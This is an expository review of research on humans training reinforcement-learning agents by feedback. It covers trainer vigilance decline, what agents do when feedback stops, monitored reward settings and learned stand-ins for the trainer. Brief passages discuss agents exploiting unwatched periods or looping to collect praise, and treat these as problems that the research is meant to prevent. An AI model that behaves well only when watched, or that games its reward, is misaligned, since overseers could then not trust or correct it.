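In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his laboratory test, people watched a hand move around a blank clock face in regular jumps and had to report its occasional double jumps. During a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). This decline, called the vigilance decrement, appears in group averages, but individual results often look quite different, and some studies find no decline.

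Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

Researchers still disagree about why attention declines during long periods of watching. Some argue that watching is hard work and depletes a limited mental resource that only rest restores. Others argue that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. In newer theories, the resource stays constant but people gradually devote more of it to other things. In the opportunity-cost model, for example, people continually weigh watching against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, mostly without noticing. Even controlled experiments haven't settled the dispute, which is close to the question of whether a silent trainer is tired or bored.

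*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) concludes that no single theory explains all the results. It describes recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. These findings are hard to explain by depletion alone, because being interested in a task doesn't replace rest.

Psychologists also disagree about what gets worse. An observer who reports fewer targets may have become less able to tell targets from other events, or may have started to report only the clearest cases. To separate these, researchers count false alarms as well as hits and calculate a measure of sensitivity:

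d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In this made-up example, an observer catches 80% of targets at the start of a watch and 60% later on:

| State of the observer | Targets caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Later, with a stricter standard | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 |
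| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Later, looking away a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.03 |

In the last row, d′ falls even though the observer sees as well as ever when looking at the display. Klein and Feltmate warn that such lapses, when the observer isn't looking, are hard to distinguish from a stricter standard combined with lower sensitivity. They describe a reanalysis of one large study that found evidence of lapses where there had appeared to be evidence of lower sensitivity. A stricter standard can be reasonable, because people often expect too many targets at first and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are.

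How much of this applies to coaching depends on the agent's skill. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which is like driving on an empty highway, from sustained attention, which is like driving through a city at rush hour. Coaching a beginner agent is closer to city driving. The Bowling trainers in Warnell and colleagues' study gave about one signal a second. As the agent improves, coaching becomes more like vigilance, because the trainer is mostly waiting for a mistake. At the pace of Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, a person watching an agent that had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone would wait about 22 hours for each mistake.

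Coaching has some advantages over a radar watch. The trainer's signals change what happens next, and some interfaces let the trainer choose the speed, a form of control that has helped people in vigilance tests. Trainers may also have chosen to take part. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that vigilance declines largely because laboratories force people to keep watch, though Hemmerich and colleagues point out that drivers of automated cars also get worse at noticing dangers over time.

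Unlike someone watching a clock hand for double jumps, a trainer has to decide how good is good enough, and that standard can drift during a session, as Ji and Chen measured for *Pref-GUIDE*.

### People who rate or supervise AI systems

Recent studies of people working with AI find similar lapses, sometimes very quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the researchers call the evidence suggestive, but one good result seems to have been enough for people to relax.

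People can also become less attentive while giving just as many signals. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts over a series of batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, most clearly for two of the three annotators. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common in the batches where agreement between the annotators fell fastest. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people were labelling automatically.

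A trainer who kept pressing "good" without paying attention could do more harm than one who stopped giving feedback, because TAMER and COACH learn from every press but ignore silence. The same concern applies to the comparisons people make to train reward models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit such data for distortions caused by changes in the rater's state.

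Measurements over many hours are harder to find. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts checked an automated grading tool only briefly at the start of a workshop, and the researchers call for studies that follow people who do this work regularly. Without such studies, it is hard to predict how good a trainer's feedback will be in the third or fourth hour.

### Attempts to hold a trainer's attention

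Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, suspected that trainers would sharply reduce their feedback once an agent was doing reasonably well, and that researchers might have to trick them into continuing. They told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris agent and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although the agent learned from both groups. Each session covered at least 720 piece placements.

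People who thought they were watching a recording gave about as much feedback throughout as the other group, and the two groups' agents played about equally well. If trainers taper their feedback mainly as a teaching method, the people who thought they were watching a recording should have kept giving it for longer. The result is therefore evidence against deliberate teaching as the main reason for tapering, at least in Tetris. It also means that designers have little to gain by deceiving trainers.

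In their next experiment, Knox and colleagues had the agent misbehave when feedback dropped. This resembles the deliberate mistake suggested earlier as a test of whether a trainer is still watching. The program kept a running measure of how often the trainer had responded, weighted heavily toward the last few moves. After a long run of feedback, the measure stood at 1. One silent turn cut it to 0.2, and a second cut it to 0.04. The lower it fell, the more likely the agent was to choose a placement it predicted the trainer would dislike.

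The researchers assigned 79 people to three groups. One group had an agent that always made the move it rated best. Another had the agent that reacted to their silence by playing badly. The third had an agent that played badly in response to someone else's silence, so trainers saw a similar amount of bad play but couldn't influence it.

Across the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, but the well-behaved agents learned to play significantly better than the agents in the other two groups. The researchers switched off the misbehaviour for the tests, so it didn't directly cause the difference. They suspect that trainers directed their feedback at bad moves, which taught the agent little about choosing between good ones, or that frustration made the feedback worse.

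Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game, reasoning that misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. In this subset, the 10 people with the reactive agent gave more feedback than the 16 with the well-behaved agent, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The comparison is also open to selection bias, because the misbehaviour affected whose agents succeeded. These results are too weak to support the claim in the paper's introduction that the technique increases feedback.

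Showing people how well they are doing is a gentler approach. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had students watch for a zero among brief flashes of the letter D and its mirror image. The task paused for ten seconds after every 90 flashes, and about half the students saw their accuracy during the pause.

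Among 595 students, those who saw no score became clearly less sensitive within nine minutes, while those who saw one finished about as sensitive as they had started. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, the score reduced the decline but didn't remove it. In a third experiment, 281 students at a different university showed no benefit from the score. These students performed better to begin with, and Robison and colleagues suggested that differences in cognitive ability might explain the result. A score display is easy to add and worth trying, but it won't help everyone.

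The same idea has had some success with agent trainers. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, let 51 people train a Tetris agent as often as they liked for a week. Some saw only the game. Others also saw a bar chart of the agent's scores in past games, or a chart of how uncertain the agent was about its moves. I have converted the reported percentage increases into multiples of the first group's average:

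| What the trainer saw | Moves trained | Feedback given | Lines cleared per game afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the game | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| The agent's past scores | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1,242 |
| The agent's uncertainty | 3.7 | 4.9 | 645 |

People who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback but trained the worst agents. The chart's bar showed how much the current board differed from boards on which the trainer had already given feedback, so any feedback lowered the bar, even if it was wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to shrink the bar instead of improving the agent.

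People who saw past scores gave only about 40% as much feedback per move as those who saw just the game, but they kept going for far longer and their agents cleared the most lines. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the ranking could be due to chance. Even so, the results are a reason not to use the amount of feedback as a measure of success.

Competition also keeps people training for longer. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), 85 people trained Tetris agents through Facebook, and some of them saw a leaderboard ranking their agent against their friends' agents and everyone else's. Those who saw it trained for longer, gave more feedback and produced better agents. Notifications about rank further raised the mean training time but lowered the median, which suggests that a few enthusiasts accounted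 for the increase. The notifications did not improve the agents.

People with better agents tended to look at the leaderboard more often. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign of the leaderboard's influence, but keen trainers may simply check their rank more, or people may enjoy looking at a ranking when they are near the top.

*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest test, in which 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the Super Mario game. The study divided them into four groups, with or without competition and with or without an instruction to use facial expressions as well as key presses. In all four groups, feedback rose at first and then fell sharply. Competition increased feedback only during roughly the first 1,000 steps.

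Competition still improved the agents' learning significantly (p = 0.035), and it helped the best trainers most. Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man agents also did best when human input came early. If early feedback is the most useful, a designer may do better by collecting as much as possible while the trainer is fresh than by trying to counter the later decline.

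## What happens to learning when the feedback stops

If a designer collects most of the feedback while the trainer is fresh, the agent will operate without feedback most of the time. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) uses the term *feedback stop* for the moment when the trainer leaves. The agent cannot tell whether a silent trainer has left, is tired, or is content. What it does next depends on how its update rule handles missing feedback.

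### How each update rule handles silence

In COACH, the policy doesn't change when the trainer is silent, so it stays as it was after the last press. The agent keeps what it has learned and also its remaining mistakes. In the earlier example of a trainer who ignores any advantage below 0.2, the praise stopped once the agent went up from the start corner 80% of the time. If the trainer leaves at that point, the agent will keep going right the other 20% of the time indefinitely. If it has the same 80% chance of choosing correctly at each of the route's nine moves, it will complete the route without a wrong move only 13% of the time.

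Deep COACH avoids this problem because its agent always takes the most likely action. But it replays stored feedback. If the designer lets the replay continue after the trainer leaves, the policy keeps changing in response to old praise, including praise for partly correct actions that the trainer would no longer accept.

TAMER ignores silence too. The feedback model survives, so the agent's behaviour in familiar situations stays the same. In the version of Deep TAMER that Arakawa and colleagues describe, the network goes on training on stored signals every few steps. It may come to fit those signals better, but it gains no information about moves that the trainer never judged. (Some systems, such as *GUIDE*, let a learned model supply the missing feedback.)

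Silence does more harm when a program treats feedback as ordinary reward, because it then counts each silence as a reward of zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested a simple learner of this kind, called M+0, in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. For each action in each situation, M+0 averages all the trainer's feedback, including the zeros.

Suppose the right action has received two approvals, for an average of 1. A wrong action has received two approvals by mistake and one disapproval, for an average of 1/3. After five silent turns, the right action's average is 2/7, or 0.29, and the agent switches to the wrong action. After one more silent turn, the wrong action's average falls to 1/4, and the agent switches back without having learned anything new. A companion learner called M−0, which ignores silence as TAMER does, would have stayed with the right action.

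### When silence carries information

A dog trainer who gives treats for good behaviour and never punishes is still telling the dog something by withholding a treat. Loftin and colleagues built their main method, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), on this idea. In their model the trainer first judges whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was right stays silent with probability μ₊, and one who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ₋. So

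P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

SABL starts by treating every action as equally likely to be right, and updates these probabilities after each turn with Bayes' rule. In the following example, ε is 0.1 and there are four possible actions, so each starts at 25%. The agent tries one and the trainer does nothing.

| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Chance of silence if right | Chance of silence if wrong | Probability that the action was right |
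|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | 7% |
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 60% |

The same silence can therefore count strongly against an action, strongly for it, or not at all. In 227 training sessions with volunteers, many of whom had trained dogs, trainers mostly rewarded in 125, both rewarded and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6, and rarely did either in 3. Paid online workers used both rewards and punishments much more often than the volunteers did. SABL can do very badly if its designer assumes the wrong habit for the trainer, so Loftin and colleagues also built I-SABL, which estimates that habit from the feedback so far.

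The test used a virtual dog that had to run towards rats approaching from twelve points around the screen. I-SABL learned the correct response to all twelve in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL set up for a balanced trainer. Most trainers in this comparison had experience with dogs and favoured rewards, which suits I-SABL.

These results are good while the trainer is still there, but the same reasoning can go badly wrong once feedback stops. Suppose SABL is set up for a trainer who mostly rewards, and it assigns 99% probability to one action and splits the other 1% evenly among the remaining three. That action is 297 times as likely to be right as any rival. Each silent turn multiplies this ratio by 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. After four silent turns the ratio is below 1, and the agent drops an action it had learned correctly. A version set up for a trainer who mostly punishes makes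 the opposite mistake, growing more certain of whatever it is doing.

The model has no separate case for an absent trainer, and Loftin and colleagues note that it doesn't account for trainers who change their habits partway through. A program that draws conclusions from a lack of feedback needs other evidence that somebody is watching. The controller that MacGlashan and colleagues used for the TurtleBot could pause training, which would solve this problem if the trainer remembered to pause it before leaving.

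### How small errors become a performance ceiling

While the trainer is present, they can respond to a mistake with more feedback. After feedback stops, the remaining mistakes contribute to a performance ceiling, the level at which the agent stops improving although better performance is possible. That ceiling can be surprisingly low in tasks that need many correct decisions in a row, because if each decision is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of getting n right in a row is pⁿ.

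| Accuracy per decision | 10 decisions in a row | 50 decisions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

An agent that makes the right move 90% of the time may look well trained to someone watching individual moves, but it fails a ten-step task about two times out of three. The last few percentage points of accuracy are also the hardest for a trainer to teach, because by then the agent rarely makes mistakes to correct.

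The formula underestimates success when the agent can recover from mistakes. On the small grid, an agent that takes a wrong step loses a point but can step back, whereas a robot cannot undo dropping a glass. The formula also simplifies by treating errors as independent. A frozen agent that always takes the action it rates highest will repeat the same mistake whenever it reaches the same situation. Its 0.9 may mean that it handles nine situations perfectly and always fails in the tenth, so it does well at some tasks and never succeeds at others.

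More coaching before the feedback stops raises the performance an agent can reach only if it addresses what limits the agent. Often the limit is a situation the trainer never saw the agent in. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room laid out as a 10-by-10 grid. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it could observe these scores only in the left half of the room. A neural network trained on the scores from the left half learned to predict them, and the robot used the predictions everywhere.

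The robot watered the right half about as well as the left when both sides had the same kind of plants. The researchers then put cacti in the right half only and deducted a point each time the robot watered one. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. The cacti looked different to the robot, but nothing in its experience connected that difference with a penalty. A few corrections in the right half would probably have helped more than hours of extra feedback in the left.

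The trainer's judgement also limits what the agent can learn. From the explicit feedback in their studies, Loftin and colleagues estimated that volunteers gave the wrong feedback 8.5% of the time and that workers in one online study did so 3.4% of the time. One participant reported hitting the wrong buttons at first. Later feedback can correct an occasional slip, but not if the trainer judged that situation only once. Repetition doesn't correct a mistaken belief, because a trainer who thinks a poor Tetris move is good will confirm it every time. The trainer's skill at judging matters here, and it can exceed their skill at playing, as it did for most of the Bowling trainers.

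Even an agent that has learned its task perfectly can start making mistakes if the task changes after the trainer leaves. If somebody moves the goal on the small grid to another corner, a COACH agent will keep walking to the old one, and TAMER's feedback model will keep predicting praise for doing so. Neither program detects the change. People's preferences can also change while the surroundings stay the same. The users who taught Cobot to start roll calls, for example, may have tired of them within months. Earlier coaching can't prevent these problems, so someone has to return to coach the agent again.

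### Forgetting before the trainer leaves

TAMER can also lose earlier lessons while the trainer is still giving new ones. In all of MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot tests, it tended to forget old behaviour after learning something new, and the trainer had to repeat feedback. In one test, the robot was supposed to travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, then taught the same for the cylinder. By the end of the cylinder lesson, the robot had forgotten part of the ball lesson and drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

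An agent forgets old lessons when new feedback changes weights that those lessons also depend on. The forgetting therefore stops when the feedback stops, but the only person who could repair the damage is then gone. A trainer who teaches five things and leaves straight after the fifth may end up with an agent that no longer does the first properly. Checking every earlier behaviour before leaving takes time, and so does repeating old feedback, which teaches the agent nothing new.

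The evidence comes from a single trainer, who was also a co-author of the competing method, and the paper describes the forgetting without measuring it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, had earlier taught a robot multiple behaviours with unmodified TAMER, so forgetting does not make TAMER unusable on robots. Deep TAMER should also reduce forgetting, because it trains repeatedly on stored signals.

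### What if the trainer left satisfied?

Stopping feedback once the agent has learned the task is sometimes harmless. If the task has few situations, the trainer has checked them all, and nothing will change later, a frozen policy is what the trainer wants.

However, the rat-chasing task shows that trainers' satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues told participants to end a session when they felt that the dog had learned the task well enough or would not learn any more. In the first of two studies, the dog had learned all twelve responses in only 53% of the sessions with SABL, 17% with M−0 and 19% with M+0. Some of these trainers had presumably given up, so the figures don't show how many were satisfied with a flawed dog. But the task had only twelve situations and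 four possible moves, and anyone could see which move was right in each situation.

A trainer can easily miss a flaw even here. Suppose the dog responds correctly to eleven of the twelve starting points, and the rats arrive at random. A trainer who watches ten chases before leaving has a 42% chance, or (11/12)¹⁰, of seeing no mistakes. Seeing all twelve points at least once takes about 37 rats on average, and most real tasks have far more than twelve situations.

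### Handing over to environment reward

A task that supplies its own score gives the agent something to learn from after the trainer has left. Arakawa and colleagues designed DQN-TAMER for this purpose. It trains two neural networks side by side. One is a feedback model, Ĥ, trained on the person's signals as in Deep TAMER. The other, Q̂, estimates action values from environment reward, using a standard method called a deep Q-network (DQN). The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

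α_q × Q̂(s,a) + α_h × Ĥ(s,a)

Both weights start at 1. The human weight, α_h, is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves roughly every 6,900 steps and approaches zero. At first Q̂ contains little useful information, and the trainer's feedback guides the agent's choices. Suppose that later Q̂ is 0.3 higher for action A than for action B, while Ĥ is 1 higher for B than for A. The agent chooses B, as the trainer prefers, until α_h drops below 0.3, after about 12,000 steps. It then chooses A, based on what it has learned from the environment.

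The researchers tested this on two small tasks. In Maze, the agent starts five squares from a goal on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. It loses 0.01 points per step and gains 1 at the goal. In one version it knows its coordinates, and in a harder one it sees only the eight squares around it. In Taxi, the agent drives on a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off somewhere else. It loses a point per step, gains 20 for a correct delivery and loses 10 for a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. An episode in either task can last up to 1,000 steps.

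A program acted as the trainer, giving +1 if a move shortened the distance to the target, counted in squares and ignoring walls, and −1 otherwise. In Taxi, the target was the passenger before the pick-up and the destination after it. To make the program more like a person, the researchers had it skip some moves at random and delayed its signals by up to two steps. It gave no more feedback after 30 episodes.

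The experiments compared DQN-TAMER with Deep TAMER, a plain DQN without human feedback, and a DQN that added the feedback to the environment reward, averaging results over 30 runs. Deep TAMER stagnated after the feedback stopped, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the environment reward and did better than all three alternatives in both tasks. Adding feedback directly to the reward helped when the feedback arrived immediately, but in Maze the benefit disappeared when it was delayed.

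Arakawa and colleagues infer that Deep TAMER stagnated because it depends entirely on human feedback. That is surely part of the explanation, but the simulated trainer's feedback was also limited. It was negative for every step of a detour around a wall. In Taxi it depended only on distance, which picking up a passenger doesn't shorten. An agent that learned only from this feedback might have stopped improving even if the feedback had continued.

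The simulated trainer also gave feedback at a steady rate and then stopped all at once, rather than tiring or tapering off. The only real person in the study used facial expressions to train a small robot car in a physical maze, and the camera and software misread about 15% of them. The car learned the maze, but this demonstration included no comparison with other methods.

The fading schedule has its own weakness, because it lowers the human weight according to the number of steps, whether or not the trainer is still there. If the trainer leaves after 30 episodes of 100 steps each, the human weight is still 0.74. If those episodes all run to the 1,000-step limit, the weight has already dropped to 0.05. A trainer who stays longer gradually loses influence over the agent, without any sign of it.

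Knox and Stone proposed a handover of this kind in 2010, under the name TAMER+RL. A person first trains a feedback model with TAMER, then leaves, and the agent starts ordinary reinforcement learning with the finished model as a guide. The agent can add the predicted feedback to the environment reward, or add it to the action values only when choosing a move, as DQN-TAMER does. It can also let the feedback model pick the move some of the time. In each case the designer usually reduces the model's influence over time, so that its errors don't limit the agent permanently.

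Adding predicted feedback to the reward is the riskiest of these options, because it changes what the agent is trying to maximise. The agent could again start stepping off the route and back on to collect praise. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term *shaping* for adding a second signal to the environment reward. Knox and Stone point out in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that in animal training the word means rewarding successively better approximations of a behaviour.

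Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of added reward is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over an episode, which are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bonus, so if the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total shifts equally and the best policy stays the best.

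On the small grid with γ = 0.99, suppose the start corner has a potential of 1 and the cell above it has a potential of 2. Going up gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, and going back down gives 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01. With the second reward discounted, the round trip totals 0.98 − 0.99 × 1.01, or about −0.02, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

A designer can therefore leave a fixed potential in place after the trainer has gone, without needing to fade it out. But the theorem doesn't cover learning speed, and a misleading potential can slow the agent's learning. The theorem also requires a score for states, whereas people mostly judge actions, so the designer has to convert their feedback into potentials first. Adding raw predictions of praise to the reward doesn't carry the same guarantee.

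DQN-TAMER, TAMER+RL and potential-based shaping all need an environment reward that a program can measure and that matches what the trainer wants. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that environments seldom come with such rewards, so someone usually has to program them. This is easy for a maze but much harder for a robot that should tidy a room the way its owner likes. If the match is imperfect, the handover can undo some of the coaching. Suppose a trainer teaches the grid agent to avoid one cell that the score treats as harmless. As the weight on human feedback fades, the agent will start crossing that cell whenever the cell is on a shortest route.

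### Rewards that exist when nobody is watching

In some tasks, the agent can see its score only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors in the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it gets no reaction, but the owner still doesn't want water on the floor. The robot should not conclude that all behaviour is equally good, or that it can avoid punishment by keeping out of sight.

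Parisi and colleagues express this mathematically by separating the reward from what the agent sees of it. The environment produces a true reward, r, after every action, and a separate process, the *monitor*, determines what the agent sees, r̂. In the simplest case, r̂ either equals r or takes the value ⊥, meaning "no reward visible". The monitor has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home, and the agent can incur a penalty for being monitored. The agent's goal is still to maximise the true rewards, minus any such penalty. In this model, feedback stops when the monitor switches to ⊥ permanently.

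The symbol ⊥ means that the agent did not observe the reward, not that the reward was zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that in tasks with sparse rewards, the agent sees every reward, though few are informative. In a monitored task, the agent may incur a penalty of −10 without seeing it.

Parisi and colleagues showed why this matters on a three-by-three grid, where the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 10 for entering certain cells. The agent could give up 0.2 points to see the reward for a move. When the program counted unseen rewards as zero, the agent learned to cross the penalty cells without checking the reward, and checked only when it expected the reward to be positive. When the program skipped learning from unseen rewards, the agent checked at every step, because it had learned only about moves whose rewards it had seen. The program found the best policy when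 it kept a running average of the rewards seen for each action in each cell and used that average whenever the reward was hidden. The agent then avoided the penalty cells and stopped checking.

The running average serves much the same purpose as TAMER's surviving feedback model and has the same limit. It works only if the agent has seen every reward under some circumstances. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) deals with tasks in which some rewards always stay hidden. Such tasks are "unsolvable" because no amount of experience can reveal the best policy. The paper's agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. Suppose one path leads to a snake, another leads to gold, and a third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The agent takes the gold because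 it assumes the third path leads to a snake.

Pessimism of this kind would also discourage the agent from trying new things while the trainer is still around to react. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore set aside some episodes for finding rewards that the agent hasn't seen yet. In those episodes it favours actions that might still draw a reaction. After n tries without one, it puts the highest plausible chance of a reaction at

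1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how much certainty the designer wants. With β = 3, the figure is 26% after 10 silent tries and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually turns to other actions.

The method found the best cautious policy even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, but learning was much slower. The researchers proved an upper limit on the number of poorly chosen steps that grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. The limit is therefore 20 times as large with 5% feedback as with certain feedback. For a trainer with an hour to spare, it would make sense to have the agent try unfamiliar actions during that hour and keep to familiar ones afterwards. Parisi and colleagues similarly suggest that the household robot could save its experiments for when the owner is home.

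Mohammedalamen and Bowling added caution to their plant-watering robot as well. They trained 500 networks from different random starts to predict the score. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for strange ones. The program repeatedly drew ten of the networks and improved the robot's policy using the one that predicted the lowest score. The watched half of the room now contained cacti, and the unwatched half also had plants of types the robot had never seen. With a single network, the robot watered one of these types about four times per episode. The cautious version watered it about 80% less and watered the ordinary plants slightly more often.

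All of this work assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that any reward the agent sees is the real one. Human feedback often violates this assumption. A trainer might praise a half-right move early in a session and object to the same move an hour later. If the trainer leaves in between, an agent that has stored the praise as the move's true reward will keep making that move.

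## Models that stand in for the absent trainer

Another way to keep an agent improving after the trainer leaves is to build a model of the trainer. While the trainer is present, the program records each situation, the agent's action and the trainer's feedback, and fits a neural network that predicts the feedback from the situation and action. After the trainer leaves, the agent keeps practising with the network's predictions in place of the trainer's feedback.

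Saunders and colleagues' Blocker was a stand-in of this kind, though it only had to recognise danger. In the two-phase scheme, the predictions become rewards for an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, rather than determining the agent's actions directly as they do in TAMER. The algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward over a whole episode. That search can find good moves that nobody judged, but also bad moves that the network happens to score highly.

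### Ten minutes with a trainer and ten without

*GUIDE* reports a test of the scheme with 50 adults who had no experience of the tasks or the algorithm. They gave continuous feedback between −1 and 1 for up to 10 minutes per task, and the agent then trained for another 10 minutes without them. The program shifted each feedback value back in time to allow for the trainer's delay in responding, then added it to the environment reward for that earlier step. The shift was two seconds in one task and one second in the others, which the researchers chose after trying the tasks themselves.

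One task is a version of Bowling. In another, Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze and sees only the parts it has explored. It earns 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step, and each episode lasts at most 15 seconds. Hide-and-Seek uses the same rewards, but the target is an opponent that runs away.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the two mazes, the coached agents reached success rates up to 30% higher than the same reinforcement-learning algorithm achieved from environment reward alone, and they matched it in half the training time. They also did up to 50% better than a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers adapted to these tasks. Averaged over all 50 trainers, the lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 percentage points.

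The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative than the one with Deep TAMER, because it shows what the human feedback added. The winning agents learned from the environment reward as well as from the person, whereas Deep TAMER learned only from the person, so their lead over it doesn't come only from using feedback better.

The evidence for the stand-in itself is weaker. *GUIDE* shows a few of the stand-in's predictions on episodes it had not seen, and they look sensible. A stronger test would take agents at the end of the coached phase and train some with the stand-in and others on environment reward alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement in the second ten minutes came from the stand-in. Some of the benefit of coaching clearly came earlier, since after two minutes of feedback the coached agents already explored the treasure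 maze more efficiently than the uncoached ones. The uncoached agents caught up by the end of training.

A model that stands in for the trainer also copies the habits of whoever it learned from. Participants who scored higher on six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes tended to train better agents.

### When the trainer's standard moves

A network that predicts raw scores works best if the trainer gives similar behaviour similar scores throughout, but Ji and Chen suspected that trainers' standards change over time. For example, a trainer may praise any exploration early in a treasure hunt, but later give the same wandering a lower score because they expect the agent to head for the treasure.

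To check, they used a pretrained image network to turn each short stretch of play in the 50 trainers' recordings into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking stretches got similar numbers. They then plotted each stretch as a point on a map, coloured by the feedback it had received. If trainers were consistent, neighbouring points would have similar colours. In the two mazes they mostly didn't, though the mismatch was less obvious in Bowling. For one trainer, Ji and Chen also picked out pairs of nearly identical stretches at least 100 time steps apart, and found that the trainer had often scored the two very differently.

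This is good evidence that the scores are inconsistent, but weaker evidence of drift, because a trainer who got distracted, or whose delay varied, would produce a similar map. Direct evidence of drift would be scores for the same behaviour moving in one direction during the session. Drift is still a plausible explanation, since MacGlashan and colleagues found in their virtual-dog experiment that people judge an action against what the agent has done before.

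Ji and Chen avoid the problem by comparing only scores that are close together in time. Their program slides a window of ten consecutive scores, or five seconds, over the recording. It compares all 45 pairs of scores in each window and records which behaviour in each pair the trainer rated higher. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records no preference.

Suppose a trainer first gives 0.6 for exploring a new corridor and 0.2 for turning back, then eight minutes later gives 0.1 for exploring and −0.3 for turning back. If the agent mostly turned back early on and mostly explored later, turning back could average close to 0.2 and exploring close to 0.1. A network fitted to the raw scores would then rate turning back higher, even though the comparisons within each window favour exploring.

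Ten minutes of feedback at two scores a second yields 1,200 scores, which can form more than 10,000 different pairs. The pairs add no new judgements, and because both scores in a pair come from the same time window, no pair directly compares the agent's behaviour in the first minute with its behaviour in the ninth. But when Ji and Chen removed the window and compared scores from any part of the session, the agents did noticeably worse.

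### Learning rewards from comparisons

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a rule that connects them to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the total reward that the reward model predicts for a clip. On the small grid, suppose clip A shows the agent going up from the start corner and then right, and the model predicts rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 1.2. In clip B the agent steps onto a forbidden cell and off again, for predicted rewards of −0.1 and 0.3 and a total of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model expects the person to choose A with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%.

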